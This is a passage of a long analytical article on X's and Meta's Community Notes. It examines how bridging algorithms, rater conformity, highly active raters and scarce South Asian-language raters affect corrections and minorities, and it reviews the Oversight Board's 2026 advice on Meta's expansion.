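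Their work also comes closest to studying the people whom posts harm. Among roughly 27,000 notes from March 2024 to March 2025, most of those on conspiracy theories dealt with fringe subjects such as the moon landing and the flat earth. The "Great Replacement", the claim that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants, was less likely to receive a note. After two hurricanes in autumn 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about the disasters. Some false claims circulating at the time had endangered relief workers. Only 10 per cent of the 50 posts had a visible note, and these notes took a median of 46 hours to appear. Half of the remaining posts had proposed notes that had not received enough helpful ratings.

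These studies measured how often a correction appears. They did not measure what happened to the immigrants or relief workers, or whether a note would have spared them any harm. Linking a missing correction to harm requires further evidence, such as the finding by Wojcik and colleagues that people who see a note are less likely to share the post.

If a country's main divide does concern a minority, deadlock between the camps can protect the minority as well as harm it. The left can keep a note that repeats the measles rumour hidden by rejecting it, and the right can do the same to a note that refutes the rumour. But the harm is greater, because the post spreading the rumour is public from the start, and if both notes stay hidden, readers see it without a correction.

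Bridging can have a similar effect on a feed. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied it to 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version improved the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it could push down links on controversial topics. The researchers suggest that a ranking across many topics may need to take the topic into account. An article about discrimination might then be ranked against other articles about discrimination instead of against recipes. This would keep the subject visible, though the article that both camps prefer could still be one that demeans the group facing discrimination.

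### A minority that the main divide does not concern

Suppose the treatment of a minority is not a partisan issue, and each camp contains similar proportions of sympathisers and opponents. As in the library example, Community Notes then works much like a majority vote with a high threshold when people rate a note about the minority.

A note that protects a minority avoids the deadlock between the parties, but it still needs goodwill from both. This remains true when the axis matches national politics more closely, because the closer match helps the software detect agreement between the parties, not between the minority and its neighbours.

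Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted a second axis to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. Their first axis separates left from right. They interpret the second, which is largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. Adding the second axis improved predictions of ratings left out of the fit, while a third added little. This is much stronger evidence for a second division than Wojcik and colleagues had in 2022. X has added separate models for particular topics and groups of raters, but each still uses a single axis.

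X publishes a smaller share of the notes that divide raters along the second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. The measles note could go unpublished in this way because it cites a health department, and raters who distrust health departments may reject it whatever they think of the immigrant community.

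Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of the unpublished notes may just be less helpful. They also found that these notes got the same low intercept whether the model had one axis or two, so adding a second axis would not get them published unless X also changed its rule. The intercept did change in the library example because the camps there were so unequal. With ten people at one end and ninety at the other, a model without the second axis averages over all hundred people, while a model with it takes the midpoint between the two camps. The two figures are the same if the camps are equally large.

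The weak third axis does not rule out other divisions either. The test again averages over all ratings, so a division that matters a great deal to a few hundred families could still look like noise. Meta's Oversight Board has advised caution in countries that a single axis does not fit, but these families would face this difficulty even in a country that a single axis fits well. Speakers of small languages have a more basic problem, because their notes often get too few ratings for any axis to matter.

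### Raters who anticipate the result

So far we have assumed that raters report what they think. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that X gives them a reason not to. In September 2022 the platform introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes.

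In their model, a contributor has a private opinion $r^*$ of a note, which follows the Community Notes equation plus some random noise. She also expects the platform to settle on some outcome $m$. She wants to stay close to both, and the best compromise is to report

$$a = \rho\, r^* + (1-\rho)\, m$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on her own opinion. Suppose that she privately rates a note 0 but expects it to succeed with a 1. If $\rho$ is 0.7, she reports 0.3. (X offers only three answers, so a real rater would have to round this up or down.) Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that $\rho$ is lower for more controversial notes, where the pressure to guess the outcome is probably stronger.

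Their central theorem describes what happens when the platform fits its usual model to such reports. With very many raters and notes, and with the true note factors taken as known, a rater's estimated position is on average

$$\hat f_u = w f_u + (1-w)\,c$$

Here $f_u$ is her true position, and $c$ is a constant on the majority's side of the axis. The weight $w$ is the average of $\rho$ over all notes, weighted by the square of each note's factor. The model pulls every rater towards the same point on the majority's side, and pulls harder the more raters conform on divisive notes.

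Suppose there are two notes, a mild one with a factor of 0.1, which people rate honestly ($\rho = 1$), and a divisive one with a factor of 1, for which $\rho$ is 0.8. Because the average weights each note by its squared factor, the divisive note almost completely determines it, and $w$ is 0.80. Let $c$ be 0.5. The model places a minority rater at −0.3 if their true position is −0.5, and at +0.02 if it is −0.1. It puts every rater whose true position is between −0.125 and 0 on the majority's side in this way. It places a majority rater at +0.5 correctly. The minority therefore looks smaller and more moderate than it is. Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that the estimated intercept of at least one note will be wrong however many ratings the platform collects.

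"Minority" here means the smaller side of the learned axis, which may include two fifths of all raters. The theorem is not about ethnic or religious groups, whose members may be on either side. But the reporting formula applies to anyone who expects to be outvoted. A member of the immigrant community who expects a demeaning note to succeed has the same reason to rate it helpful or leave it unrated. If members conform in this way, the ratings understate the harm before the software calculates a score.

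The data from before and after the change fit this account. They run from June 2022 to May 2023 and are split at 1 October. Between the two periods, the share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and those predicted from their positions fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of ratings that raters on the smaller side gave to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

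These comparisons can't isolate the effect of Rating Impact. Twitter made notes visible to all its American users that same October and relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time. Either change could have altered who rated and how. Established raters shifted more than newcomers, which is evidence against new arrivals explaining the whole change. The study gives good reason to suspect that raters conform, but its estimates of how much they conform are less trustworthy.

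As a remedy, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the outcome. The platform would fit the model once, measure the average squared gap between each rater's ratings and the model's predictions, and refit the model with each rater weighted by the inverse of that average. Under this scheme, a consistent dissenter on the smaller side of the axis would keep her influence. On later data, the reweighting cut the median prediction error by 28 per cent and the mean by 6 per cent.

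A member of a group that the axis misses might lose influence instead. Suppose a rater is near the middle of the axis, and the average squared gap between her ratings and the model's predictions is 0.04 on most notes. The other tenth of the notes she rates demean her community, and she rates these 0.7 lower than the model predicts. Her overall average squared gap rises to 0.085, and her weight falls by more than half. The model treats her as unreliable because its axis doesn't account for her objections.

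### How much a few raters matter

Some raters are also far more active than others. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people up to December 2025. A fifth of the raters had given about four fifths of the ratings.

The study estimated raters' political leaning from their ratings of notes on posts by accounts that earlier research had labelled Republican or Democratic. A rating counted as hostile to a party if it supported a critical note on a post from that party's side, and as friendly if it opposed one. The most active tenth of raters divided into two clearly separate camps, with a shift towards the Republican side, while less active raters were more mixed. This measure describes how people rate, which may partly reflect their choosing to look at posts that annoy them. The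 most active raters also returned to the same authors far more often than would be expected by chance.

Nudo and colleagues then ran X's published code again without the most active raters. Removing ten people took 4,587 of 152,565 published notes off display, or 3 per cent. It also changed the status of 7,768 notes that the software had classed as not helpful. When they removed 10,000 people, less than 1 per cent of all raters, the overlap between the old and new sets of "not helpful" notes fell to 69 per cent. Deleting any large block of ratings would change some results, so these changes are not all due to the raters' politics. The simulations also hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, but other people might have rated more if the most active raters had been absent.

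This instability is both a risk and an opportunity for a targeted group. People who rate thousands of notes about politicians may decide whether a note about the group is shown, without knowing much about the group. But each rater can rate a note only once, so the most active raters have more influence only because they rate more notes. A few dozen members of the immigrant community could decide the close cases by joining and rating every note about it, as long as X's filter did not remove them for disagreeing too often.

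## South Asian languages on X: too few raters

A few committed raters can decide close cases on Community Notes, but a note becomes a close case only after other people have rated it. In June 2025 the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, published *X's Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis*, which argues that notes in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali and the region's other languages often lack those other raters. South Asian languages accounted for 1,737 of the 1.85 million notes in X's public archive, or 0.094 per cent. South Asia has a quarter of the world's people and about 4.9 per cent of X's monthly users. If its languages' share of notes matched its share of users, there would be about 90,000 such notes, though part of the gap exists because many South Asians use X in English.

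In a typical week, contributors wrote fewer than ten notes in each language. Before a national or state election, the number rose ten- to twentyfold for two or three weeks, then fell back.

### What share of the notes appears

According to the Center, fewer than 40 per cent of South Asian drafts met X's publication requirements, compared with about 65 per cent of English ones. These figures cannot be the shares of notes that users can see, although the Indian fact-checking site BOOM read them that way in *X's Community Notes Rarely Visible In South Asian Languages, Study Finds*. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, counted 413,950 English notes from September 2024 to June 2025, and only 7.81 per cent of them had helpful status.

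A month after the report, Bassett (2025), the Center's director of research, gave much lower figures in *How X's Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation*, counting 1,608 South Asian notes, of which 37 had ever appeared. Both publications give the share of the archive as 0.094 per cent, which fits the report's total of 1,737 notes but not 1,608, and Bassett does not explain the difference. It hardly affects the publication rate, since 37 is 2.3 per cent of 1,608 and 2.1 per cent of 1,737. The more credible comparison comes from *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025), in which the Trusted Information Alliance, an Indian group that defends professional fact-checking, also cites the Center for a rate of 2.30 per cent, against 8.25 per cent worldwide.

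The 40 and 65 per cent may be shares of a smaller group of notes. Bassett describes them as the proportions that pass a test for bridging after first passing a test of helpfulness, although X's published method has no such first test. If at least 93 South Asian notes had passed the first test, 37 published notes would be less than 40 per cent of them.

### The "40 per cent" rule

The Center says a note passes the first test if at least 40 per cent of its raters find it helpful. This looks like a misreading of the publication threshold. Alimohammadi and colleagues also give that threshold as 0.4, but it applies to the note intercept, which already takes bridging into account and is not a percentage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos list further checks in X's current system, including a minimum for net helpful ratings and a limit on how far a note's factor can be from zero, but no 40 per cent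 rule.

If the global mean $\mu$ is 0.3, as in the library example, and all raters are equally lenient, a note that 40 per cent of each camp finds helpful has an intercept of only about 0.10. About 70 per cent of each camp would have to find it helpful for it to appear.

### Why unanimous approval can fail

The Alliance counted notes in ten languages up to December 2025. A note has a verdict if X has classed it as helpful or not helpful.

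| Language | Notes | With a verdict | Helpful | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1,264 | 51 | 40 | 389 |
| Urdu | 544 | 12 | 9 | 204 |
| Tamil | 224 | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| Malayalam | 83 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Marathi | 70 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Telugu | 21 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Kannada | 13 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bengali | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Gujarati | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Punjabi | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An accurate note in one of these languages can fail at several points, even if everyone who reads it approves.

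Some of the approvals may not count, because the 2024 Community Notes documentation requires a new rater to make at least ten ratings before any of them can affect a score. Someone who reads only Bengali would have had to rate every Bengali note on X to qualify, and someone who reads only Punjabi could not have qualified at all. Qualifying to write notes is harder still, because contributors must first help five notes reach a verdict, as Stewart and colleagues explain. No Marathi note had reached one, so a person who rated only Marathi notes could not have earned the right to write notes.

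If the ratings do count, the model may put them down to leniency. Suppose that five people rate the same ten accurate Marathi notes, and nothing else, and find all ten helpful. Suppose too that the model places all five at the middle of the axis of disagreement, since, as Goyal and colleagues point out, it treats new raters as neutral until it has enough of their ratings. Every rating is 0.7 above the global mean of 0.3. The model can explain this by lenient raters or by helpful notes, and it chooses the mixture with the smallest total penalty. With $R$ raters and $N$ notes, each note's intercept comes to about

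$$i_n \approx 0.7 \times \frac{R}{R+N}$$

With five raters and ten notes, each note's intercept is 0.23, so all ten notes stay hidden. Twenty equally approving raters would raise it to 0.47 and publish all ten, and at least 14 are needed. If the model also attributes some of the approval to a shared viewpoint, the intercepts are lower and even twenty raters may not be enough. The five could show that they are not lenient by rating bad notes unhelpful, but a small archive gives them few chances to do so.

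Now suppose the raters' other ratings show that all five are no more lenient than average and are at +1 on the axis. A note that all five find helpful gets an intercept of about 0.12. Five hundred raters at +1 would produce almost the same number, because the model can explain their approval by viewpoint with little penalty. If one of the five were at −1 instead and still found the note helpful, the intercept would rise to about 0.67. The note needs only one helpful rating from the other side, but a small pool may have no rater with that viewpoint.

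The missing rating also has to come soon. X usually locks a note's status after two weeks, according to Stewart and colleagues, though notes scored by two of its newer models stay open. An election brings a surge of draft notes, and most of them need ratings from both sides before interest fades.

### How much of the gap scarcity explains

The status of 86 per cent of the Alliance's notes was "needs more ratings". A note can have that status even if it has many ratings, so this figure alone isn't evidence of a shortage of raters. Stewart and colleagues found the same status on 88 per cent of the English notes they counted.

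Andreou and Sirivianos provide a better test with data from June 2026. They found that X had published 8.39 per cent of 2,540 Hindi notes and 10.85 per cent of notes in all languages. They counted only notes with at least five ratings, which raises both rates. The Hindi rate amounts to about 213 published notes, compared with the 40 the Alliance found six months earlier. The two teams identified languages differently, so the increase is uncertain, but Hindi coverage has probably grown.

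They then recalculated each language's rate as if its notes had received the same numbers of ratings as notes worldwide. Greek rose from 7.76 to 11.68 per cent and Korean from 14.19 to 22.83, but Hindi rose only to 9.29. By this estimate, a shortage of ratings explains a little over a third of the Hindi shortfall. The rest could come from more divisive subjects, a one-sided set of raters, weaker notes or, in part, chance, and the data can't distinguish between these. The estimate also leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings, for which scarcity matters most. Publication also attracts ratings, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

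A language with few notes can still do well. Serbian had only 1,818 notes in Stewart and colleagues' data, but 24.26 per cent of them were helpful, the highest share among the larger languages. The system barely worked, though, for languages with fewer than about 100 notes. Of those 48 languages, 42 had no helpful notes.

### Two abusive drafts

The scarcity of raters also complicates the evidence on abuse. The Center describes two drafts in which contributors used the feature to insult people. One, in Hindi, called voters of India's Congress party "Italian-mafia supporters", apparently a jibe at its Italian-born former leader, Sonia Gandhi. The other, in Urdu, called every member of Pakistan's police a *haram-khor*, a parasite or cheat. Neither appeared, which the Center attributes to the helpfulness screen in one case and the bridging test in the other. X doesn't have two tests of that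 kind, but both drafts clearly failed to get the approval they needed.

Bassett nevertheless warns that a slur could appear if opposing groups are all hostile to its target, which is the library problem again. The two drafts count somewhat against the idea that bridging readily lets abuse through. Bridging should stop notes like the Hindi one, because its target is one of the political camps. The Urdu draft is more interesting because it failed even though people of many political views may resent the police.

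But X hides nearly all notes in these languages. If it publishes 2.3 per cent of them, two drafts picked at random would both stay hidden about 95 per cent of the time, whatever they contained. A better test would compare abusive and civil drafts with similar numbers of ratings. The material for that test may exist, since by the Alliance's account the Center classed 4.5 per cent of the South Asian notes, or roughly 75 drafts, as harmful or divisive in tone.

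The Center and its research director, Bassett, also disagree about whether anything besides ratings would stop a note containing a slur. The Center's report describes a policy check that holds notes with hate speech or personal data for human review. Bassett writes that X relies entirely on ratings to control the tone of notes.

### Recruitment, thresholds, translation and filters

The Center recommends recruiting contributors in local languages, starting six to eight weeks before each election, and translating an interface that is still largely in English. This is the most direct way to address the shortage of raters. But new recruits need notes to rate before their ratings count, and they help with the one-sided note only if some of them come from the missing side. The Center asks for ideological and regional diversity, and for a mix of rural and urban contributors. The recommendation does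 not mention religion or caste, though the Alliance considers posts that target people by religion or caste among those Community Notes is least able to handle. The Alliance describes one post that targeted a demographic group. A contributor submitted a note citing a published fact-check, but the note remained hidden. A thousand new Hindi raters might get such a note published, but they might include very few members of the group the post attacks.

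Lowering thresholds for small languages is quicker to introduce but riskier. X has already partly done this with separate scoring models meant to make publication easier where contributors are few, but these don't reach everyone. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X's model for language groups had not decided the status of any of the 149 published Greek notes, and that 1,885 of the 1,921 Greek notes had no group assigned.

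If X lowered the threshold for Marathi from 0.40 to 0.20, the ten notes with five raters would appear because they score 0.23, but the note with five like-minded raters would not because it scores 0.12. To publish that note, X would have to lower the threshold to about 0.1, and then five allies could publish anything they liked as long as the other camp didn't notice.

Even the cut to 0.20 would make it harder for a minority to block a note. In the library example, 72 of 90 neighbours approve of a note that demeans the immigrant community. At a threshold of 0.40, 13 unanimous objectors from the community can keep it hidden, but at 0.20 it would take 55. A lower threshold thus makes it easier to publish notes that attack a targeted group as well as notes that defend it.

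Columbia Journalism Review describes an organised campaign against a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note became visible about three hours after its author proposed it. The person who posted the claim asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day it had disappeared. Researchers found at least twenty other appeals of this kind. In a language with a few hundred contributors, a much smaller following could do the same. A lower threshold for showing notes would make a correction harder to vote down, but would also make it easier for the same followers to vote a false note up.

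Bassett proposes instead that agreement within a small, credible group should carry as much weight as agreement within a larger English one. The formula already largely does this. Five neutral raters whose leniency is known to be average can give a note an intercept of 0.68, and five hundred can raise it only to 0.70. But the formula has no information about who the five are. If they are newcomers from one party and the model treats them as neutral, their agreement counts as impartial. Goyal and colleagues try to get more from each rating by also estimating each rater's quality, which could reduce the number of ratings a note needs but cannot supply the opinion of a camp that has not rated.

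Machine translation might supply more raters. The Center suggests translating a Hindi or Nepali note into English and showing it to other contributors in the region. That would immediately enlarge the pool, and regional raters would probably understand the "Italian-mafia" insult, which an American might take literally. If X used raters worldwide, a note about Indian Muslims could satisfy the formula because the American left and right agreed on it. That would not show that Hindus and Muslims in India agree on the note.

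For this reason, one of the Center's less prominent suggestions may be the most useful. It would group contributors by how they rate subjects known to divide the region, including conflicts between religious communities, and require approval from more than one group. (This seems inconsistent with its complaint that requiring agreement between people who usually disagree is "seemingly an arbitrary" rule.) Religious minorities could then have their own group and something close to the veto that a recognised cluster has on Polis. But every group would need raters, so the requirement would hide even more notes until enough raters had been recruited.

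The Center and Bassett both recommend a civility filter, which would work without raters and could have stopped the two abusive drafts at submission. It would not help the accurate notes that stay hidden, and a contributor could still demean a community in polite language. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research showing that automated moderation performs worse outside English, so the filter would be least reliable in the languages with the fewest raters.

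## The Oversight Board's 2026 advice on Meta's community notes

In late 2025, Meta published community notes only in the United States and could still decide which other countries to include. In November it asked its Oversight Board for advice, and the Board replied on 26 March 2026.

### What Meta asked

Meta asked the Board what should count against introducing notes in a country, and how to weigh these factors at scale. Meta suggested five factors: little freedom of expression, no free press, government restrictions on the internet, low digital literacy, and too little of the disagreement that the algorithm needs. Under the last, it mentioned countries where people disagree along "socio-ethnic" lines more than by political ideology. Its stated worry was that these countries might get fewer notes, not that notes might attack an ethnic group.

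Meta also asked the Board to leave aside product design and the algorithm, since the product might still change. In a public comment, DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025), who study platform abuse and content moderation, objected that nobody could judge where the system was safe without examining how it worked. A lack of notes in minority languages, for example, matters far more in some countries than in others. They urged the Board to give no opinion until Meta had released much more information. Hattotuwa (2025), in *Submission to Meta Oversight Board*, argued that Meta should have to show why any country was safe to include, rather than ask which countries to leave out.

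The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* neither endorses nor opposes expansion. It examines the algorithm but does not evaluate the American programme.

### How notes could come to target a minority

The Oversight Board's argument about minorities starts with how the software infers contributors' viewpoints. Meta told the Board that it uses only past ratings for this and ignores whom contributors follow or what they like. A technical expert gave the example of a country with a prominent divide between liberals and conservatives, where contributors nevertheless rate notes according to whether the post contains a meme or supports a particular football star. The software would then learn the division over memes or football, because that division best explains the ratings.

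The people most at risk may also not be among the contributors. They may lack reliable internet access, fear reprisals or speak a language that the system doesn't support. The ratings then leave out their disagreements with everyone else, so the software models only the divisions among contributors.

If the remaining groups share a prejudice against the missing group, that prejudice can become the "bridge" between them, and the system may publish notes that express it. The Board warns that, in a conflict, two dominant groups hostile to a third could publish notes that incite violence against it.

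The danger exists even when the software learns the right division, since the ban in the library example won when the software correctly separated left from right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results from thirteen countries therefore address the worry about memes and football but not the one about shared prejudice.

Hattotuwa instead writes that where the parties agree on targeting minorities, the algorithm fails because it cannot identify disagreement. But parties that agree about a minority usually disagree about plenty of other things, which is enough for the algorithm to work. It then treats their agreement about the minority as a sign of a note's quality. This is worse for the minority than Meta's scenario, in which a lack of disagreement leaves a country with fewer notes.

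### Harm that notes cause and harm they fail to prevent

The Board assessed these risks under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and Meta committed to in 2021. Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products, even if it did not contribute to that harm.

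The Oversight Board separates the duty to avoid causing harm from the duty to prevent it. Community notes cause harm when they create or heighten a risk, for example when a published note demeans a minority or a government identifies and punishes a contributor. They fail to prevent harm when a false post does damage and no correction appears in time. The Board advises Meta to give more weight to the harm that notes cause, because it considers avoiding such harm the company's most direct responsibility under the Guiding Principles. It adds that this guidance cannot be absolute and that the other factors are no less important.

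The two kinds of harm correspond to the two errors in the measles example, publishing a harmful note and withholding a protective one. A family that loses its income may suffer equally in either case. But there is good reason to treat the cases differently when deciding where to launch, because Meta can avoid the harmful note by not launching in a country, but that does not supply the missing correction.

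This reasoning assumes that notes add to whatever protection a country already has. In the United States, they replaced Meta's programme of paying professional fact-checkers. Meta could reduce the distribution of a post that a fact-checker rated false, but it does not do this when a post receives a note. Hattotuwa argues that Meta violated the Guiding Principles by ending this protection before it knew whether notes worked. If Meta did the same elsewhere, it would be partly responsible for the missing corrections, though the Board's scheme would still class them as harm that notes fail to prevent. The Board treats the presence of fact-checkers as relevant but makes no recommendation about keeping them, because Meta had not asked about that.

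Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months of the American programme, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. Over a similar period, it put fact-checking labels on roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. Counting notes in one case and labelled posts in the other can hardly explain the whole gap. Notes also depend on fact-checkers for sources. The Trusted Information Alliance cites research finding that X displayed 12 per cent of notes that cited a fact-checking organisation, compared with 8.3 per cent of all notes.

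The two kinds of harm can be hard to separate, as with manipulation. The Board cites an estimate by Truong and colleagues that bad-faith raters can keep helpful notes they target hidden if they make up 5 to 20 per cent of all raters. The Board treats this as harm that the system causes, but the families are no better off if the same note stays hidden because too few people rated it.

### The evidence for the argument about minorities

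The Oversight Board had little data on Meta's system, so it relied mostly on research about X. It acknowledged that Meta's platforms differ from X in size, in who uses them and in how posts spread. Meta gave the Board some figures in confidence, including the number of contributors, the number of notes written and published, and the average time to consensus. Meta had said publicly that about 6 per cent of notes were published.

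X's data is also a poor guide to individual countries. DiResta and Mantzarlis note that X's public data does not record contributors' locations, so researchers must use language as a substitute, which works only for languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Japanese. Notes in Japanese earn helpful status almost 40 per cent more often than the global average, for reasons nobody has established. DiResta and Mantzarlis also think Meta's description of its algorithm suggests that agreement across viewpoints matters less there than on X. If they are right, a note could succeed on Meta with more one-sided support, which would make findings from X harder to apply to Meta.

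The Board gives one example to support the claim that shared prejudice produces harmful notes. It writes that a group of South Asian non-governmental organisations presented "some evidence" of harm from majority dominance on X in India. The Board calls the example limited and hard to generalise from, but considers the risk plausible enough for Meta to assess. It does not name the organisations or describe any notes.

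The Board cites the Alliance's submission on language, but the Alliance's example of a post attacking a demographic group involves a correction that stayed hidden. The two abusive drafts that the Center for the Study of Organized Hate cites were never published either. Arithmetically, a platform could publish a note because rival groups shared a prejudice, but these cases don't show that happening.

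### The 2024 British riots

Some of the Board's evidence comes from Britain. After an attacker killed three children in Southport in July 2024, false claims spread that he was a Muslim immigrant. Rioters attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Amnesty International (2025) cites an estimate that posts on X speculating that the attacker was Muslim, a refugee or foreign drew 27 million impressions within 24 hours.

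The Oversight Board reports that five prominent accounts that pushed false information had more than 430 million views. Of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots, one received a community note. The PDF of the Board's opinion links to a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online hate. The study examined advertisements that X ran near the five accounts' posts. The accounts belonged to the influencer Andrew Tate, the former television presenters Laurence Fox and Calvin Robinson, and two leaders of the far-right group Britain First, according to Marketing Beat's *X places Olympics ads alongside hate-filled far right posts* (2024).

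The Center's own total for these accounts appears to be lower. Social Media Today quotes the Center as counting 260 million views in the week after the attack. In another document, the Oversight Board links to a separate Center study that attributes 434 million views to Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist who was not one of the five. The Board may have confused the two totals or used a figure for a longer period.

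The count of one note in 1,060 posts is also hard to interpret. The Board does not report how many of the posts were false, how many had a proposed note, or who rated those notes. Demos, a British think tank, provides better evidence because it examined proposed notes as well as published ones. Its findings appear in several places:

- Fewer than 5 per cent of the proposed notes appeared, according to Big Issue.
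- On the first day of rioting, notes took an average of 19 hours to appear, as the journalist James Ball reports. Posts with misinformation and an unpublished note drew 86 million views, counting only posts still online nearly a year later.
- Notes were "largely invisible to users", as quoted in Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons*.

Research that Jahangir cites found that X takes 15 hours on average to publish a note, by which time a post has usually reached 80 per cent of its audience. A rough calculation can compare the effect of this delay with the effect of notes never appearing. If 5 per cent of proposed notes appear, each after 80 per cent of the views, and every post has the same audience, then only 1 per cent of views of these posts come with a note. Publishing the same notes instantly would raise the share to 5 per cent, while publishing every proposed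 note, but just as late, would raise it to 20 per cent.

On these assumptions, notes that were never published mattered more than notes published late, though both mattered a great deal. The calculation overstates what publishing every note would achieve, because some of the drafts were probably wrong or unnecessary. Research that the Board cites found that long delays also make a note less likely to reach the consensus it needs to be published.

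Neither figure shows whether it mattered who was rating. A correction might have failed because too few people rated it in time, because left and right disagreed about immigration, or because raters on both sides disliked the people it defended. X's public data could help distinguish these explanations. If there were too few raters, the note would have few ratings. If raters split politically, it would have many ratings and a large note factor. If both sides rejected it, it would have many ratings, a factor near zero and a low intercept. A badly written note would show the same pattern as one both sides rejected for other reasons, so someone would also have to read the notes.

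The riots support the Board's doubts about relying on notes in a crisis, but they are not evidence for its argument about shared prejudice. If that argument is right, harmful notes will appear, whereas the figures from Britain concern corrections that did not appear.

### Several axes of disagreement

Experts on bridging algorithms told the Oversight Board that the software could technically model several axes of disagreement at once. The Board agreed that this could reduce the risk to minorities. Meta may already do something similar. It writes in its request that the algorithm also considers whether helpful ratings come from people with "differing viewpoints on similar topics", but it doesn't explain how. If Meta compares viewpoints on immigration separately from viewpoints on sport, the software might detect a disagreement between immigrants and their neighbours that it would miss if it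 combined ratings on all subjects.

The experts are right about what the software could do, but adding axes can't help a minority whose members don't rate notes. The publication rule may also need to change, since Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second axis did not raise the intercepts of notes on X that divided people along that axis.

Some experts also told the Board that the algorithm was meant to find limited areas of agreement, never to capture every political division, and that such agreement can supply useful context even in a society with many overlapping divisions. This is a fair answer to the complaint that notes neglect the most divisive subjects, but a weak one to the objection about prejudice, because a shared prejudice is also a limited area of agreement.

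### Rules that remove dangerous content

Meta's main defence is that notes only add context, and that it removes dangerous content under separate rules. Contributors can report notes that break these rules, before or after publication. Ayalew and O'Sullivan, in *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, accept that notes add context but consider them a weak response to extremist content and political violence.

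Rules can protect people whom the score does not account for, but only from what the rules forbid. Meta's misinformation rule covers imminent physical harm and interference with political processes such as elections. It would probably not cover a measles rumour that led to families losing their jobs, unless the rumour also put them in physical danger.

Rules against hateful language might still cover the rumour, or a note that repeats it. But Hattotuwa reports that Meta's revised rules allow users to call immigrants "filthy" and LGBTQ+ people "mentally ill". If so, a note that uses such terms could satisfy both the rules and the raters. The rules add little protection when they reflect the same prejudice as the raters.

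Enforcement can also make a post less likely to get a helpful note. Contributors choose posts from a feed, and when Meta's software predicts that a post breaks the rules, it moves the post lower in the feed while it waits for human review. The Oversight Board points out that these may be the posts that most need a note. If a reviewer decides that the post is allowed, it stays up, but fewer contributors have seen it.

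### The recommendations and Meta's response

The Board recommended seven country-level factors and the action that each calls for.

| Condition in the country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Omit until Meta proves that it can protect contributors |
| High-risk election | Do not introduce before or during the election if safeguards are insufficient |
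| Crisis or protracted conflict | Do not introduce |
| Languages that Meta cannot support | Delay |
| Violent divisions that do not fit a single axis | Use extreme caution and test in more familiar countries first |
| History of large disinformation networks | Omit at first |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Omit |

The argument about minorities leads to some of the mildest advice in the table. The Board wants to give the most weight to harm that the system itself causes, which includes notes that target a disliked group. Yet unless a country is also in a crisis or conflict, or meets another condition for omission, the Board asks only for caution and gradual testing. It reasons that every society has several divisions to some extent, so Meta need not omit every country where they are complex. This is sensible given how little evidence the Board had, but it could overlook a minority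 in a country where a single axis fits well and both camps are hostile to it.

The Board suggests measuring the risk with rankings such as those of V-Dem, a research project on democracy. It admits that V-Dem's figures are better at showing how polarised a country is than what people are divided about, so it also tells Meta to consult experts on the countries concerned.

The Board formally recommends that Meta report every six months during the initial expansion on its criteria for choosing countries and how it applies them. The Board also wants Meta to publish the results of tests before each launch and to release data equivalent to X's. Outsiders could use that data to study the algorithm, but without demographic information they could not tell whether a minority was missing. A voluntary survey might reveal this, though collecting demographic information could be dangerous in a country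 that persecutes the minority.

Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated on 5 June 2026, marks the formal recommendation as "implementing in part". Meta intends to tell the Board about its progress and "any criteria" it considers, which may include a risk matrix and delays around elections. Meta acknowledges that harm caused by notes should weigh more heavily. Its response does not commit to the six-month schedule or discuss minorities or additional axes.

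Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* stresses that the advice is not binding. Jahangir reports that by December 2025 Meta had committed to implementing, or exploring whether it could implement, 80 per cent of the Board's 326 recommendations. That share is high, but it includes recommendations that Meta may explore and never implement.

By September 2026, Meta's expansion had only reached the sign-up tests in Latin America. When Meta asked for advice, its system already supported six languages, including Spanish and Portuguese, so starting there fits the Board's preference for places where Meta has the language capacity. None of the six was an Indigenous American language, so people who speak only such a language could not have taken part.

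### Consulting affected people

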